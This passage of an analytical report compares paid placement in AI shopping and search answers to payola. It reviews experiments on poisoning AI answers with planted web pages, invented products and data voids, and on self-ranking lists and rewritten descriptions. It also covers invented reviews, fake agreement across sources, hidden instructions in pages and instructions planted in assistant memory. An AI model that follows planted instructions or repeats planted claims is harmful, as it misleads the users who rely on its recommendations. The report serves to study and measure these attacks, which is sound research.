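The three systems also gave different answers. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini listed Kambala first every time, while Perplexity never listed it. Two ChatGPT answers could differ even when they used the same search query and cited the same sites. A seller's page can therefore reach the model and still have no effect on a particular answer.

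Answers vary even within a short period, so daily changes in news or software can't explain all the variation. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, repeated Swiss shoppers' questions up to ten times within a short period. Of the brands that appeared in either of two answers to the same question, on average only 33% (for sporting goods) to 48% (for consumer electronics) appeared in both.

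Kumar seems to have found the opposite. He tracked whether a given brand appeared each time a given AI system answered a given question, and in 77.5% of cases the brand either always appeared or never did. Only 6.8% fell in the unstable middle range, where the brand appeared in 30% to 70% of answers.

The findings are compatible because a list can change constantly without ever including an obscure brand. In most of Kumar's stable cases, the brand never appeared. Household names were in 73% of answers the first time Ranqo checked, and small brands were in 11%. Some of the stability may come from small samples, since Kumar included cases with as few as three runs. A brand with a 10% chance of appearing in each run would be missing from all three runs 73% of the time.

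A seller who pays to appear in AI answers buys a higher probability of being recommended. A famous brand may already be recommended almost every time, so it has little to gain. A small brand has much more to gain, but its probability may start near zero.

### Why "top three" guarantees are easy to fake

The general manager of one Chinese agency told CCTV's reporters that it could get clients "among the top three on any AI platform". The agency had served more than 200 clients in a year. A promise like this means little unless it specifies the question, the AI system and how often the client has to appear.

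If a brand appears in the top three in 10% of answers, an agency that asks the same question 20 times has an 88% chance of seeing it there at least once. The agency can then send the client a screenshot of that answer. Stan Ventures, which sells placements itself, has warned that consultants could rerun prompts in this way. The agency can also choose a question for which few companies compete, such as which hot tub is best for sciatica.

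Honest agencies can also misjudge their own results. Chen Mo, who runs an agency, told 36Kr about a client who appeared consistently in AI answers when Chen tested them. The client then tried another device and saw competitors instead.

To test a campaign fairly, the buyer would fix the questions in advance and ask each one many times before and after the campaign. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes about 680 answers before and 680 after, by the usual statistical standard of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real change. Detecting a rise from 10% to 40% would take only about 30 each time. The AI company may also have updated its model between the two rounds, so the buyer would need to track similar questions that the campaign did not target.

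Buyers can't look up the true figure either. Spotify tells artists how many plays a playlist has produced, but Schulte and colleagues noted in April 2026 that AI companies offered nothing like the search data Google gives website owners. This leaves room for disputes. 古廿 describes a removals company that paid several thousand yuan for high rankings and spent nearly a month publishing articles as instructed. The company appeared in no answers, and the agency kept saying that results were coming and made it hard to get a refund.

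More careful sellers guarantee a place on a web page but not in an AI answer. For a year, Stan Ventures will replace any place on a list that a client loses. Dupple doesn't promise a citation and says that "nobody honestly can". SpotLister similarly charged artists for a curator's review, not for a place on the playlist.

### When is a placement worth the money?

A buyer can estimate the value of a campaign like this:

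expected gain = number of relevant queries × change in probability of being recommended × purchase rate × margin − fee

The purchase rate should count only people who buy because of the recommendation, and the margin is the profit on each sale before the fee.

Take a hot tub maker that buys five list places from Stan Ventures for $1,350. All the other figures here are invented. People ask AI systems 2,000 relevant questions in a year, the places raise the chance of a recommendation from 10% to 15%, 1% of the people who see an extra recommendation buy a tub, and each sale brings in $2,000:

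2,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 × $2,000 − $1,350 = $650

The whole gain comes from one extra sale. If the chance rose by only three percentage points, the company would lose $150. The company would struggle to tell these outcomes apart, because one sale more or less in a year could easily be luck.

The calculation may also explain why makers of hot tubs and industrial fittings are such good customers. With a margin of $10 a sale and everything else the same, the company would need 270,000 relevant questions to break even. A hot tub maker needs only one buyer, while most playlist campaigns in music lose money on their direct plays and artists hope for a rare hit.

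The change in probability is the hardest figure to find. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) provides indirect evidence from repeated runs of the same prompts. The odds that an AI system named a company were about 15 times higher on GPT, and 30 times higher on Gemini, in runs where the company's own website was among the sources. If a company otherwise appeared in 10% of answers, multiplying its odds by 15 would raise that to about 63%.

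That is a very large difference, but the website may not have caused it. A system that is already likely to name a company may look up its site. If the website does cause the difference, sellers might do better to improve their own sites than to pay for placement elsewhere, which would count against the prediction about third parties.

The benefit may not last the year either. KrASIA reports that model updates can undo a campaign overnight. Seer Interactive's *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search*, which analysed more than two million citations, found that AI models are starting to cite lists in which the publisher ranks itself first less often.

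### The industry's case for GEO

People who sell GEO argue that AI systems need help to find accurate information. A company's prices, certificates and returns policy may be out of date on one site and wrong on another, and a model can repeat the error to a customer who never visits the company's page. 古廿 thinks the useful part of GEO is keeping these facts complete and consistent, which is a job for a company's lawyers and customer service staff as much as its marketers. Yuan told 36Kr about a restaurant that quickly became more visible once it had a website with good information.

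This matters most for new and small companies. If small brands appear in 11% of answers and household names in 73%, some good products are probably missing because little has been written about them. Small record labels could defend payola on similar grounds, because it got their songs past gatekeepers who favoured established companies.

Aleyda Solis, who founded an AI optimization agency, complained that the Journal's article did not distinguish brands that deserve to appear in an answer from those that don't. The distinction is fair, but the agency charges the same fee in both cases. Airefs, for instance, offers to correct mentions that are "outdated or unflattering". Correcting an outdated price helps the shopper, but getting a publisher to soften a bad review helps only the seller, unless the review was wrong.

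AI systems are also easiest to influence on subjects where they have the least information, as the computer scientist Nick Koudas told the Journal. Small companies therefore have the most to gain from publishing good information about themselves, but their false claims are also the most likely to be believed. 古廿 describes a logistics company founded in 2024 whose agency published articles celebrating the company's tenth anniversary.

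## Whether bought mentions count as popularity in AI answers

Sellers can get AI systems to repeat claims that were paid for or invented, and on an obscure subject a single web page may be enough. Unless the page discloses the payment, an AI system has no direct way to tell a bought mention from an honest one, so both can count equally. There is much less evidence that bought mentions attract unpaid ones, or that they have much effect when many products compete for the same recommendation.

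### What could play the part of the play count

On Spotify, a paid placement produces plays, which may lead to more placements for the song. AI recommenders have no play count, but four other signals might create a similar feedback loop.

| Signal | How a bought mention could feed the loop | Does the loop close? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated mentions across retrieved pages | An AI answer repeats the claim, and people write new pages based on the answer | Bought mentions do reach answers; that they lead to new pages is plausible |
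| Rank in ordinary search | People search for the recommended product and link to it, which raises its pages in the results that the AI system reads | Plausible |
| Mentions absorbed in later training | Developers train the next model on pages that praise the product | Plausible |
| Users' clicks | The AI company records that people chose the product, and its system recommends the product more | Unknown |

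How much a loop helps the seller depends on how many further mentions each bought one leads to. Suppose each mention, bought or not, leads on average to *g* more. Ten bought mentions then become 10 × (1 + *g* + *g*² + …), which equals 10 ÷ (1 − *g*) if *g* is less than 1. If *g* is 0.2, the total is 12.5. If *g* is zero, there is no loop and the total stays at ten. The experiments described here test whether planted mentions reach AI answers, but none measures *g*.

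### Recommendations for things that do not exist

Listeners can skip a song on a paid playlist, but no customer could have tried the smart wristband that an industry insider made up for the broadcaster CCTV, because the product didn't exist.

The insider named it the Apollo-9 and gave it "quantum entanglement sensing", a blood sugar monitor and "black hole-level battery life". Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, reports that within hours the articles produced by the Liqing GEO software had led two mainstream AI models to recommend the Apollo-9 in answer to questions about smart wearable devices. Three days later several AI platforms were recommending it, according to the China Media Project, which studies the Chinese press.

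This result is surprising because smart wristbands are a crowded market with plenty of real products and reviews. It shows that the trick can work, but neither account gives the exact questions, how many times anyone asked them, or how often the Apollo-9 came up, so the recommendations may have been rare. CCTV was also making a prime-time programme for Consumer Rights Day, and the China Media Project considers the coverage part of a top-down official campaign about "AI poisoning".

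ByteDance replied that such systems had not affected its chatbot, Doubao. Alibaba said they had not affected the core reasoning capability of its Qwen model, which is a narrower claim, because a model can reason as well as before and still repeat a false article that its search step retrieved.

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, described his simpler test in the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He posted an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his little-visited personal website. It described a made-up South Dakota contest and ranked Germain first. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking. Germain also invented traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping. When the interviewer searched for them during the recording, they appeared in Google's AI Overview, the AI summary above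 its ordinary search results.

Germain's pages had almost no competition because hardly anyone else had written about either subject. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later published an article ranking herself first, but the AI system she tested still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks the main reason was that the BBC and a few blogs had by then repeated his claim, even though the BBC article said it was false. If he is right, a debunking can count as another mention. But this is a single case, and the system may have given more weight to anything on the BBC's website.

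### A made-up concept on ten AI search tools

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai ran a much larger test with better controls, described in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. They studied ten AI search tools, including ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity, Doubao and DeepSeek, and first collected 17,211 citations to learn which websites each tool tended to cite. In April 2026 they published 27 articles, covering three topics on each of nine such sites. Each article contained distinctive phrases or figures that had not previously appeared in the tools' answers or in web searches, so any that later turned up in an answer had almost certainly come from the team's articles.

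The team then put five questions about each topic to every tool, every day for a week.

| Topic | Tools that cited the articles | Answers that cited them | Answers that repeated a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| An opinion on an existing subject | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |
| An invented product | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |

The percentages in the table are on the high side because they cover only answers from tools that cited the articles, starting on the day each tool first did so. Across all ten tools, all three topics and the whole week, 17.5% of answers cited the articles and 7.5% repeated a marker.

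The invented product did much worse than the invented concept, perhaps because the questions about them differed. The questions about the concept started with its definition, which only the planted articles could supply. Those about the product started with what would suit a particular need and ended with whether to buy, so real products could compete. Liu and colleagues warn that novelty, competition and the purpose of the questions all changed together, so they can't say which mattered.

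The product test is the closest controlled equivalent of the Apollo-9, but its results are far weaker. Qwen cited the articles about the invented product in 20 of 35 answers but repeated a marker in only one. A seller could therefore pay for an article that an AI system cites, yet have almost none of its claims reach the customer. In the concept test, however, Doubao repeated a marker in 23 of 35 answers, which casts doubt on ByteDance's assurance about it.

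The tactic also worked for other invented topics. Liu and colleagues made up ten more, including products, places and food, and published only three posts about each. At least one tool cited or repeated the posts for nine of the ten topics. That was easy to achieve, since each topic had 210 chances to appear, but 32% of all the answers cited the posts and 29% repeated a marker. The number of tools that cited the posts ranged from zero to eight, depending on the topic.

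The team also paid a vendor $14 for a campaign. Within 28 minutes, the vendor had published 13 posts on five websites about an imaging technique the team had invented. Within another hour, Doubao had cited one of the posts and repeated its made-up details. This is strong evidence that a payment can lead to a mention in an AI answer, but the team made only one purchase, and no one else had written about the subject.

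### When one page is enough

A data void is a subject with little or no reliable information online. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) created 56 data voids, published a single page about each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The page showed up in 31% of the conditions they tested, nearly always as a cited source. Only 27% of the answers that used or cited a planted page included any warning about it.

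Guerra and colleagues wrote sceptical, excited and neutral versions of their questions. The sceptical versions reduced the success rate only slightly, so a doubtful user was not much safer than an enthusiastic one. The study was large enough to rule out a big effect, such as halving the odds, but not a small one.

Every question in the experiment used the planted term or its framing. To illustrate the danger, Guerra and colleagues imagine a parent who asks whether a supplement called Ulvexa is safe for a child. That parent has already heard of Ulvexa, perhaps in an online forum. Most sellers would rather have their products named when a parent asks which supplements are safe, but the experiment did not test questions like that.

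A seller can get around this by coining a term and persuading people to look it up. Marketers often invent names for product categories and ingredients, and the first company to use a name may have written every page about it. Using a narrow phrase such as "best hot tub for sciatica" is a milder version of the same tactic.

### Do more mentions help?

Mentions would work like plays only if their effects added up. Liu and colleagues tested this with six similar invented topics on Sohu, a Chinese website that many of the tools cite. They published one article about the first topic, two about the second, and increasing numbers about the others, up to 20.

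| Articles published | Citations across ten tools |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24 |
| 2 | 61 |
| 5 | 65 |
| 10 | 80 |
| 15 | 98 |
| 20 | 128 |

Twenty times as many articles produced about five times as many citations. Even this may overstate the benefit, because one answer can cite several planted articles, and an answer that cites four is not necessarily more likely to recommend anything than an answer that cites one. With five questions and ten tools, there were only about 50 answers per topic, so many of the 128 citations must have come from the same answers.

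Grok cited the articles more each time their number increased, Google AI cited them only when there were few, and ChatGPT and Qwen never cited them. Each number of articles had a different topic, so some of the rise may come from differences between the topics.

The website seems to matter more than the number of articles. In another test, Liu and colleagues published matching articles about each of five little-known places, one on a site that AI tools often cite and one on a site they rarely or never cite. The article on the often-cited site showed up first every time. The most successful of the rarely cited sites needed 20 articles before any tool picked one up, and 40 articles on a self-hosted WordPress blog had no effect within a week.

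Some often-cited sites are fairly easy to get onto. Of the 22 publishing platforms that the team tried to join, 15 had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting. So a seller can often benefit from a large site's standing for free, whereas an artist has to persuade the curator of a large playlist.

The effect of mentions may also wear off, whereas a song keeps the plays it gained on a paid playlist even after the curator removes it. Liu and colleagues deleted all 27 of their original articles after eleven days, and citations fell. The opinion articles disappeared from the answers within a day, but Doubao was still citing the deleted articles about the invented concept when the test ended four days after the deletion. If AI systems mostly fetch web pages afresh for each answer, a seller has to keep the pages online to keep the benefit.

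### The advantage of a good search rank

An often-cited site probably gets some of its advantage from ordinary search, since a page that ranks highly there is more likely to reach the model. Guerra and colleagues found that 42% of planted pages succeeded on sites that search engines had indexed, either automatically or at the researchers' request. Including new sites that the researchers left search engines to discover lowers the rate to 31%.

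But a high rank on Google isn't essential. Ahrefs' *Do Self-Promotional “Best” Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?* (2025) reports that 28% of the pages ChatGPT cited most had no visibility in ordinary search. Ahrefs sells search optimization software, so this is a vendor's estimate. Its researcher also noticed that many questionable sites rank well on Bing but not on Google, so the effect of a page's rank may depend on which search engine an AI tool uses.

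Ownership also affects which sites AI tools cite. Liu and colleagues found that Baidu's AI tool, Wenxin, gave 24% of its citations to websites owned by Baidu, nearly 14 times the share those sites received from other tools. ByteDance's tool, Doubao, favoured ByteDance's sites by about as much. Spotify similarly promotes its own playlists over those of outsiders. A site can therefore appear often in AI answers for reasons that have little to do with how many people like it.

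This loop is complete only if a recommendation improves the seller's search rank. That could happen if people responded by searching for the product by name, writing about it and linking to it. Each step is plausible, but none of these experiments tracked a product through all of them.

### Companies that rank themselves first

Sellers have a harder time getting into an AI answer when many pages cover the subject. A seller who wrote the only page on a subject supplies the whole answer. But suppose hundreds of pages cover it and the AI tool reads ten before answering. The seller's page has to be among those ten, and the other nine may still recommend something else. Most of the evidence on crowded subjects comes from self-ranking lists, which are "best products" articles in which a company puts its own product first.

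In The Atlantic's *Your Search Results Are Getting Sloptimized* (2026), Will Oremus counted at least 60 ranked lists of e-commerce services on the blog of Shopify, itself an e-commerce service. Shopify came first in every list, though the runners-up varied. When Oremus asked ChatGPT for the "best way to set up an online storefront", it listed Shopify first.

No one has to pay for a place on these lists, and anyone reading them on Shopify's blog can see who wrote them. The danger is that an AI answer repeats the ranking as if it were independent. We can't tell from Oremus's question whether that happened, because Shopify is one of the best-known companies in its business and ChatGPT might well have named it even if it had never published a list.

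Ahrefs found that, across 750 questions about software, products and marketing agencies, blog posts listing the "best" options made up 43.8% of the pages that ChatGPT used as sources. This figure includes both independent lists and lists in which companies rank themselves. Germain seems to have misremembered it in his Scientific American interview, where he said that ChatGPT cited companies' self-ranking lists about 44% of the time.

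Ahrefs also checked where ChatGPT's recommended brands appeared in 750 of these lists. Most were near the top, partly because many lists are too short to have a tenth place. The pattern weakened when Ahrefs looked only at lists with ten or more entries, and the remaining pattern is a correlation. Good or famous products tend to rank high on many lists, and ChatGPT may recommend them because of what the model learned in training rather than because of their position.

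### From 4% to 7%

Scrunch, which sells software for tracking AI visibility, came closer to measuring cause. Rijo (2026) reports in *Self-ranked brands gain AI recommendations from 4% to 7%, Scrunch finds* that the company analysed about 10,000 web pages that seven AI services cited in May and June 2026, including 818 self-ranking lists. Scrunch compared answers that cited a company's list with answers from the same AI service to the same question that did not cite it. The service recommended the company in about 4% of answers without the list and about 7% of answers with it.

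A company that was already becoming more popular might get more citations and more recommendations without either causing the other. Scrunch tested for this by setting aside every answer that cited the list. It then checked whether companies did better in the remaining answers if an AI service later cited their list. A later citation can't influence an earlier answer, so any difference must have another cause. The difference was a quarter to a third of the original three-point rise, and subtracting it leaves about two percentage points.

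Those two points may still overstate the effect. The check accounts for companies that were already on the rise, but not for differences between answers. Before answering, an AI service writes its own search queries, and it may name a company in one query but not in another. When a query names the company, the service is more likely both to find the company's list and to recommend the company. A stronger test would be to publish lists for a random selection of products and none for the rest.

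Even if the full two-point rise is real, it applies only to answers that cite the list. If a service cites the list in a fifth of answers, the company's overall chance of a recommendation rises by 0.4 points. For a company that already runs a blog, a list costs little enough that this may be worthwhile. The same rise would not cover the cost of five bought places at $1,350, since on the earlier figures the hot tub maker needed a rise of about 3.4 points to break even.

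Mentions rose much more than recommendations. AI services named the company in 39% of answers when its list was cited, up from 19%. Some of this increase could come from the citation itself, since an answer may name a company only to identify its source. In 63.9% of the answers that cited a self-ranking list, the service recommended nobody and used the list as material for an overview.

### Are AI companies already discounting these lists?

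ChatGPT cited "best" and "top" lists 30% less often in January 2026 than in December 2025, according to Seer Interactive, a marketing agency. The agency counted every page with "best" or "top" in its web address, including independent reviews, so the fall is weaker evidence about self-ranking lists than it seems.

ChatGPT was also citing fewer pages of every kind. Its total citations in the agency's sample fell 23%, from 931,000 to 719,000, while list citations fell from 160,000 to 111,000. If list citations had fallen at the same rate as total citations, there would have been about 124,000 in January, so about three-quarters of their fall came from ChatGPT citing less overall. Lists' share of citations fell from 17.2% to 15.5%, then rose to 16.7% in the first part of February.

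On the same questions, Google's AI Overviews cited lists at least as often as before. But a citation from Google may not help the company that wrote the list. Lily Ray, the search specialist whose tip led Germain to try his hot dog test, argues that Google now separates the pages it cites from the companies it recommends. In *Why Calling Yourself The Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* (2026), she warns that a company that ranks itself first may in effect be helping its rivals.

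A company that publishes a list ranking itself could easily end up helping its competitors. It has to name them for the list to look like a comparison, and an AI system that ignores the company's opinion of itself is left with only the competitors. Rijo reports that Scrunch also found a situation in which rivals on the list may benefit. Playlists carry no such risk for the artist, because a curator can add a song without praising others.

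### Can an AI answer create new mentions?

Bought pages create a feedback loop only if they influence an AI answer and that answer leads to new pages. An invented eye disease called bixonimania shows how an answer might do that.

Researchers led by Osmanovic Thunström made up the disease and posted fake papers about it as preprints, which appear online before peer review. The papers were full of jokes, and Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* mentions funding from the Galactic Triad and thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. At least one paper stated that it was entirely made up, but chatbots still presented the disease as real.

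Real scientists then cited the fake papers. NDTV's *Researchers Invented a Fake Eye Condition* identifies one such study, by researchers at a medical institute in India, in the peer-reviewed journal Cureus. The planted mentions had led to a new mention on a more respectable site, at no cost to the people who planted them. NDTV takes the citation as a sign that the researchers relied on references supplied by AI, but they could also have found the preprints through an ordinary search and cited them without reading them. No one has shown that the Cureus study makes a chatbot more likely to mention the disease.

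The same could happen with products. A blogger who asks an AI system for the best office chairs and publishes the answer creates another page for AI systems to read. If a paid article put one of the chairs in that answer, the blogger unknowingly passes on the seller's message.

Publicity can break the loop. NDTV reports that chatbots began changing their answers about bixonimania after Osmanovic Thunström revealed the experiment. Germain's hot dog title lasted longer, since Notopoulos failed to take it from him even after his own BBC article had called it false. The two cases are too different to show when a correction works, but AI companies may have tried harder to fix the false disease because it was more serious.

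### Later training and users' clicks

Mentions could also affect later models through training. If many pages praise a product, a model trained on them might recommend it even without searching. The agency Seer Interactive tells clients that work may still influence future models even if it brings no immediate citations. Agencies benefit from this belief because it lets them present a failed campaign as an investment.

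Neither Liu and colleagues nor Guerra and colleagues studied training. To test whether planted pages influence a model through training, researchers would have to publish pages about an invented product, wait for a model trained on text collected after that date, and question it with search turned off. The Apollo-9 would no longer be suitable because so many articles now describe it as a hoax. Developers often remove near-duplicate text before training, which would reduce the influence of articles that an agency's software produced from one template. A few dozen pages may also make little difference to a model trained on millions about the same kind of product.

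Clicks would be the closest equivalent of plays, because they come from customers. An AI company could record which product a person looks at after reading an answer, whether they ask for other suggestions, and, if the service handles payment, what they buy. If those records influenced later recommendations, a bought mention could start a loop much like Spotify's. The experiments described here can't detect such a loop, because researchers and reporters asked the questions themselves and bought nothing.

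AI companies may not have many clicks to learn from. Germain told Scientific American that people rarely follow the links in AI answers, and that Google's traffic to other websites had fallen by as much as 70% for some kinds of search. A click is also weaker evidence of quality than a saved song, because people have usually heard a song before they save it, but someone who clicks on a recommended office chair has only read about it. For a check as good as Spotify's, an AI company would need to know whether buyers kept the chair.

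## Text that sellers aim at the model itself

Payola requires someone to take the money. In the 1980s, a label that wanted a false report of airplay still had to pay a station to send it. A company that sells office chairs can influence an AI model without paying anyone, because the model reads sellers' descriptions when it compares chairs. The company can write text that makes the model more likely to pick its chair. None of the five predictions drawn from payola covers this, because they all involve a payment.

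The model receives its developer's instructions, the user's question and the sellers' pages as one long text, and it can't reliably tell which parts to trust or follow. Sellers can exploit this by rewording true facts in ways the model tends to favor, or by inventing reviews and other evidence. They can also try to direct the model by hiding instructions in a web page or planting them in an assistant's memory.

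### Rewriting a product page

The mildest method, rewriting a product's description, has small effects on average. *E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) matched each of 13,746 shopping requests from a Reddit forum about durable products with ten Amazon listings. For each of 2,000 of these requests, a language model rewrote the description of one randomly chosen listing, and the study tested whether five models then ranked that product higher.

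When GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the text with only a one-sentence instruction to improve the product's ranking, the product rose by just over half a place. GPT-4o-mini's rewrites lowered it by about a third of a place, and copy written like an advertisement lowered it by nearly two places.

Bagga and colleagues also used software to improve the rewriting instructions by trial and error. Fifteen very different starting instructions moved toward the same advice, which was to keep the facts accurate, use the words a buyer would use, and make the page easy to scan. Even the best refined instruction gained only about 0.3 of a place when the older GPT-4.1 did the rewriting, less than a seller would have gained by using a newer model with a basic instruction.

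A small average effect can hide large gains for a few products. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) describes a mock online shop in which an AI agent buys one of eight products. A second model was given each product's market share and rewrote one description, under instructions not to invent features. That product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4 was the shopper, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no statistically significant difference, but one raised an iPhone cover's share by 23.6 points. Playlist promotion has similarly uneven results, but rewriting a description costs almost nothing.

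### What moves a shopping agent

Adding one sentence to a product's listing can influence a model's choice as much as a discount. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) had models choose between two products with the same price, rating and specifications, one of which had an added sentence. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price difference at that point measures how much the sentence is worth.

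| Sentence added to a pair of headphones | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is popular | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0% |
| It is the maker's best-seller, with over 10,000 buyers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| It is the top best-seller, with over 100,000 buyers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% |
| Experts recommend it | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| Only a few are left | 1.6% | 0% or less | 0% |

For a $130 product, mentioning the 10,000 buyers affected GPT-4o's choices about as much as a $17 price cut. Claude Sonnet's figures are low partly because higher prices strongly deterred it, since it too usually chose the expert-recommended product when prices were equal. These were simple choices between two products, and a real shopping agent would also see reviews and search results that might outweigh one sentence.

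To make a product look popular, a seller only has to type a number, whereas a record label had to buy plays of a song or false reports of them. Buecheler and colleagues gave the models no information they could use to check the number, and a model that reads the same sentence on a real product page may be no better able to check it.

Things outside the product description also affect what agents choose. Allouah and colleagues shuffled the positions, badges, prices and ratings in their mock shop to measure each effect separately. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 chose more often from the left-hand column, and Gemini 2.5 Flash more often chose products towards the right. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. After an update, Gemini 2.5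 Flash switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top.

| Badge on a product with a 10% chance of selection | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

The shop awards these badges, so sellers can't add them themselves. But the penalty for the "Sponsored" label gives sellers a reason to prefer unlabeled promotion, such as persuasive text in an ordinary description.

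### Invented reviews and reasoning

Sellers willing to make things up may gain much more. In *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) present CORE, a method they tested on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and Grok 3. They gathered 200 products in each of 15 categories, along with the ten results Amazon's search returned for each product. They gave a model the ten results and tried to move the last one to first place.

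In the two strongest versions, the seller uses a language model to write an argument for a desired ranking and adds it to the product's description. The seller then repeatedly asks the target model for a ranking and revises the argument until the result is close to the desired one. One version reads like a shopper's reasoning, and the other like a review by a buyer who compared the product with its rivals.

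With the best version, the last product reached first place 80.3% of the time and the top three 86.6% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude 4 responded more to the reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 and Grok 3 more to the reviews. The method may work because the model has to compare ten products, and one description already contains a finished comparison.

Without the added text, the models largely kept the order they received, so the last product never reached first place. The experiment therefore started with the product that had the most room to rise.

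Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, found smaller effects in a broader test. They compared 15 methods, not including CORE, on 729 targets, mostly products, using four models to do the ranking. They made each item in a list the target in turn, and shuffled each list ten times so that a lucky position could not decide the result. The best method, which also revises its text after seeing how the model ranks it, moved 24% of targets to first place, and another 9% were already there.

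The gap between 80.3% and 24% doesn't show that CORE is three times as strong, because the evaluation script can also change the measured gain. Nimase and colleagues scored the same texts, produced by a method called StealthRank, with two evaluation scripts. The average gain was equal to 2.3 places in a list of ten with StealthRank's own script, but less than half a place with the shared script. The scripts differed in how they formatted the products, worded the question and handled the order of the list, and Nimase and colleagues did not test which of these differences mattered.

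They also measured how much of each gain survives detection. One filter was an AI judge that looked for text meant to influence a ranking system, set so that it wrongly flagged 6% of untouched descriptions. The other looked for promotional words.

| Method | Places gained in a list of ten | After the judge | After both filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error, with Llama 3.1 8B as writer | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
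| Trial and error, with Qwen2.5 14B as writer | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Full rewrite combining several styles | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Rewrite in an authoritative tone | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| StealthRank's machine-optimized text | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

StealthRank needs access to the model's internal workings, yet it produced the smallest gain and was the easiest to catch because much of its text is gibberish. Fluent sales copy is harder to filter, since honest sellers write it too. The judge flagged only 10% of the authoritative rewrites, barely more than the share of untouched descriptions it flagged.

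### False claims in a sober tone

Models can resist crude manipulation if their developers instruct them to. In a second experiment, Bagga and colleagues told the models to mark down descriptions that looked misleading or manipulative, and tried 14 kinds of manipulation. With GPT-5, extreme superlatives lowered a product by more than four places. When software revised the rewriting instructions to avoid detection, the descriptions became calm and factual, and products rose by about half a place. Bagga and colleagues conclude that, with this defence, products rise because their descriptions improve.

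But a false statement in a neutral tone doesn't look manipulative. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGEO*, tested such statements in 600 shopping cases across six kinds of product, including office chairs and baby monitors. They used ChatGPT's shopping research feature to collect candidate products and pages about them. In each case they chose three products that were not the best fit for the buyer and rewrote one seller's page at a time, keeping every other page truthful. In some rewrites, they falsely claimed that the product met a requirement, hid a limitation, or made the seller's page look like an independent buyer's guide.

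Google's open model Gemma 4 31B put the chosen product in its top three 3.2% of the time with the original page, and 3.4% with an honest rewrite in the same format as the misleading ones. The realistic misleading rewrites raised this to an average of 79.6%. Devstral Small 2 had the worst result, with a rate 83.2 points higher for misleading rewrites than for an honest one. The larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash did little better, as its rate rose from 4.6% to 72.6%.

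In these cases the lie produced nearly all the gain. Gemma's answers suggest that it worked by obscuring the product's flaw. The product reached the top three 92.8% of the time when the answer left out the flaw, compared with 58.6% when the answer still identified it. Telling models to ignore commands in the pages changed the success rate by three points or less, since most of the rewrites used false evidence, not commands.

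### Hidden instructions and fake agreement

The crudest approach is to hide a command in a web page where the model will read it and a person won't. This can work only if the model mistakes the command for an instruction from its user or developer, which current models seldom do. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), Chen, Ren and colleagues tested 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced one to three of the top results of a real search with pages promoting a particular product or service.

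| What the seller fakes | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| A hidden instruction to the model | 0.3% |
| The short summary shown in search results, above a neutral page | 1.2% |
| Hidden factual claims | 2.4% |
| One page that looks like an authority | 14.2% |
| Several apparently independent pages that agree | 24.8% |
| An authority, a review that cites it and a forum post that cites both | 37.2% |

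Payola buys praise from several people who seem unconnected to the seller. With fake agreement, the seller produces the same kind of praise by posing as all of those people.

Chen and colleagues found that success rose with the number of different sources but not when one source was repeated. Repetition may still help in other settings. *ANTIDOTE* (2026), a paper on defences, describes how repeated reviews can distort a ranking without adding any facts about the product.

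### Instructions in an assistant's memory

Many AI assistants can now remember a user's preferences from one conversation to the next. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were trying to plant their own preferences in that memory. A website offers a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant follows that instruction, the company may have an advantage in later conversations about different questions.

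A planted memory has an advantage over a command hidden in a web page because it arrives as if the user had typed it, and an assistant is supposed to do what its user asks. The closest equivalent in streaming would be a button that promised a song's lyrics but also saved the song to the listener's library.

Microsoft's researchers looked at links in email traffic over 60 days and found more than 50 of these prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries. All were real businesses. Some provided health or financial services, and one sold security products. Free software makes the buttons easy to add, and its makers advertise it as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs".

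These figures count only attempts. Microsoft did not measure how many assistants stored the instruction or whether any of them later recommended the company. It says results varied between assistants and that some previously reported behaviour no longer occurred. The researchers looked only at links that passed through email, so they would have missed many buttons that appear only on websites.

### From the laboratory to a live answer

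Most of these experiments hand the model a list that already contains the seller's page. In a live system, the page has to get there first:

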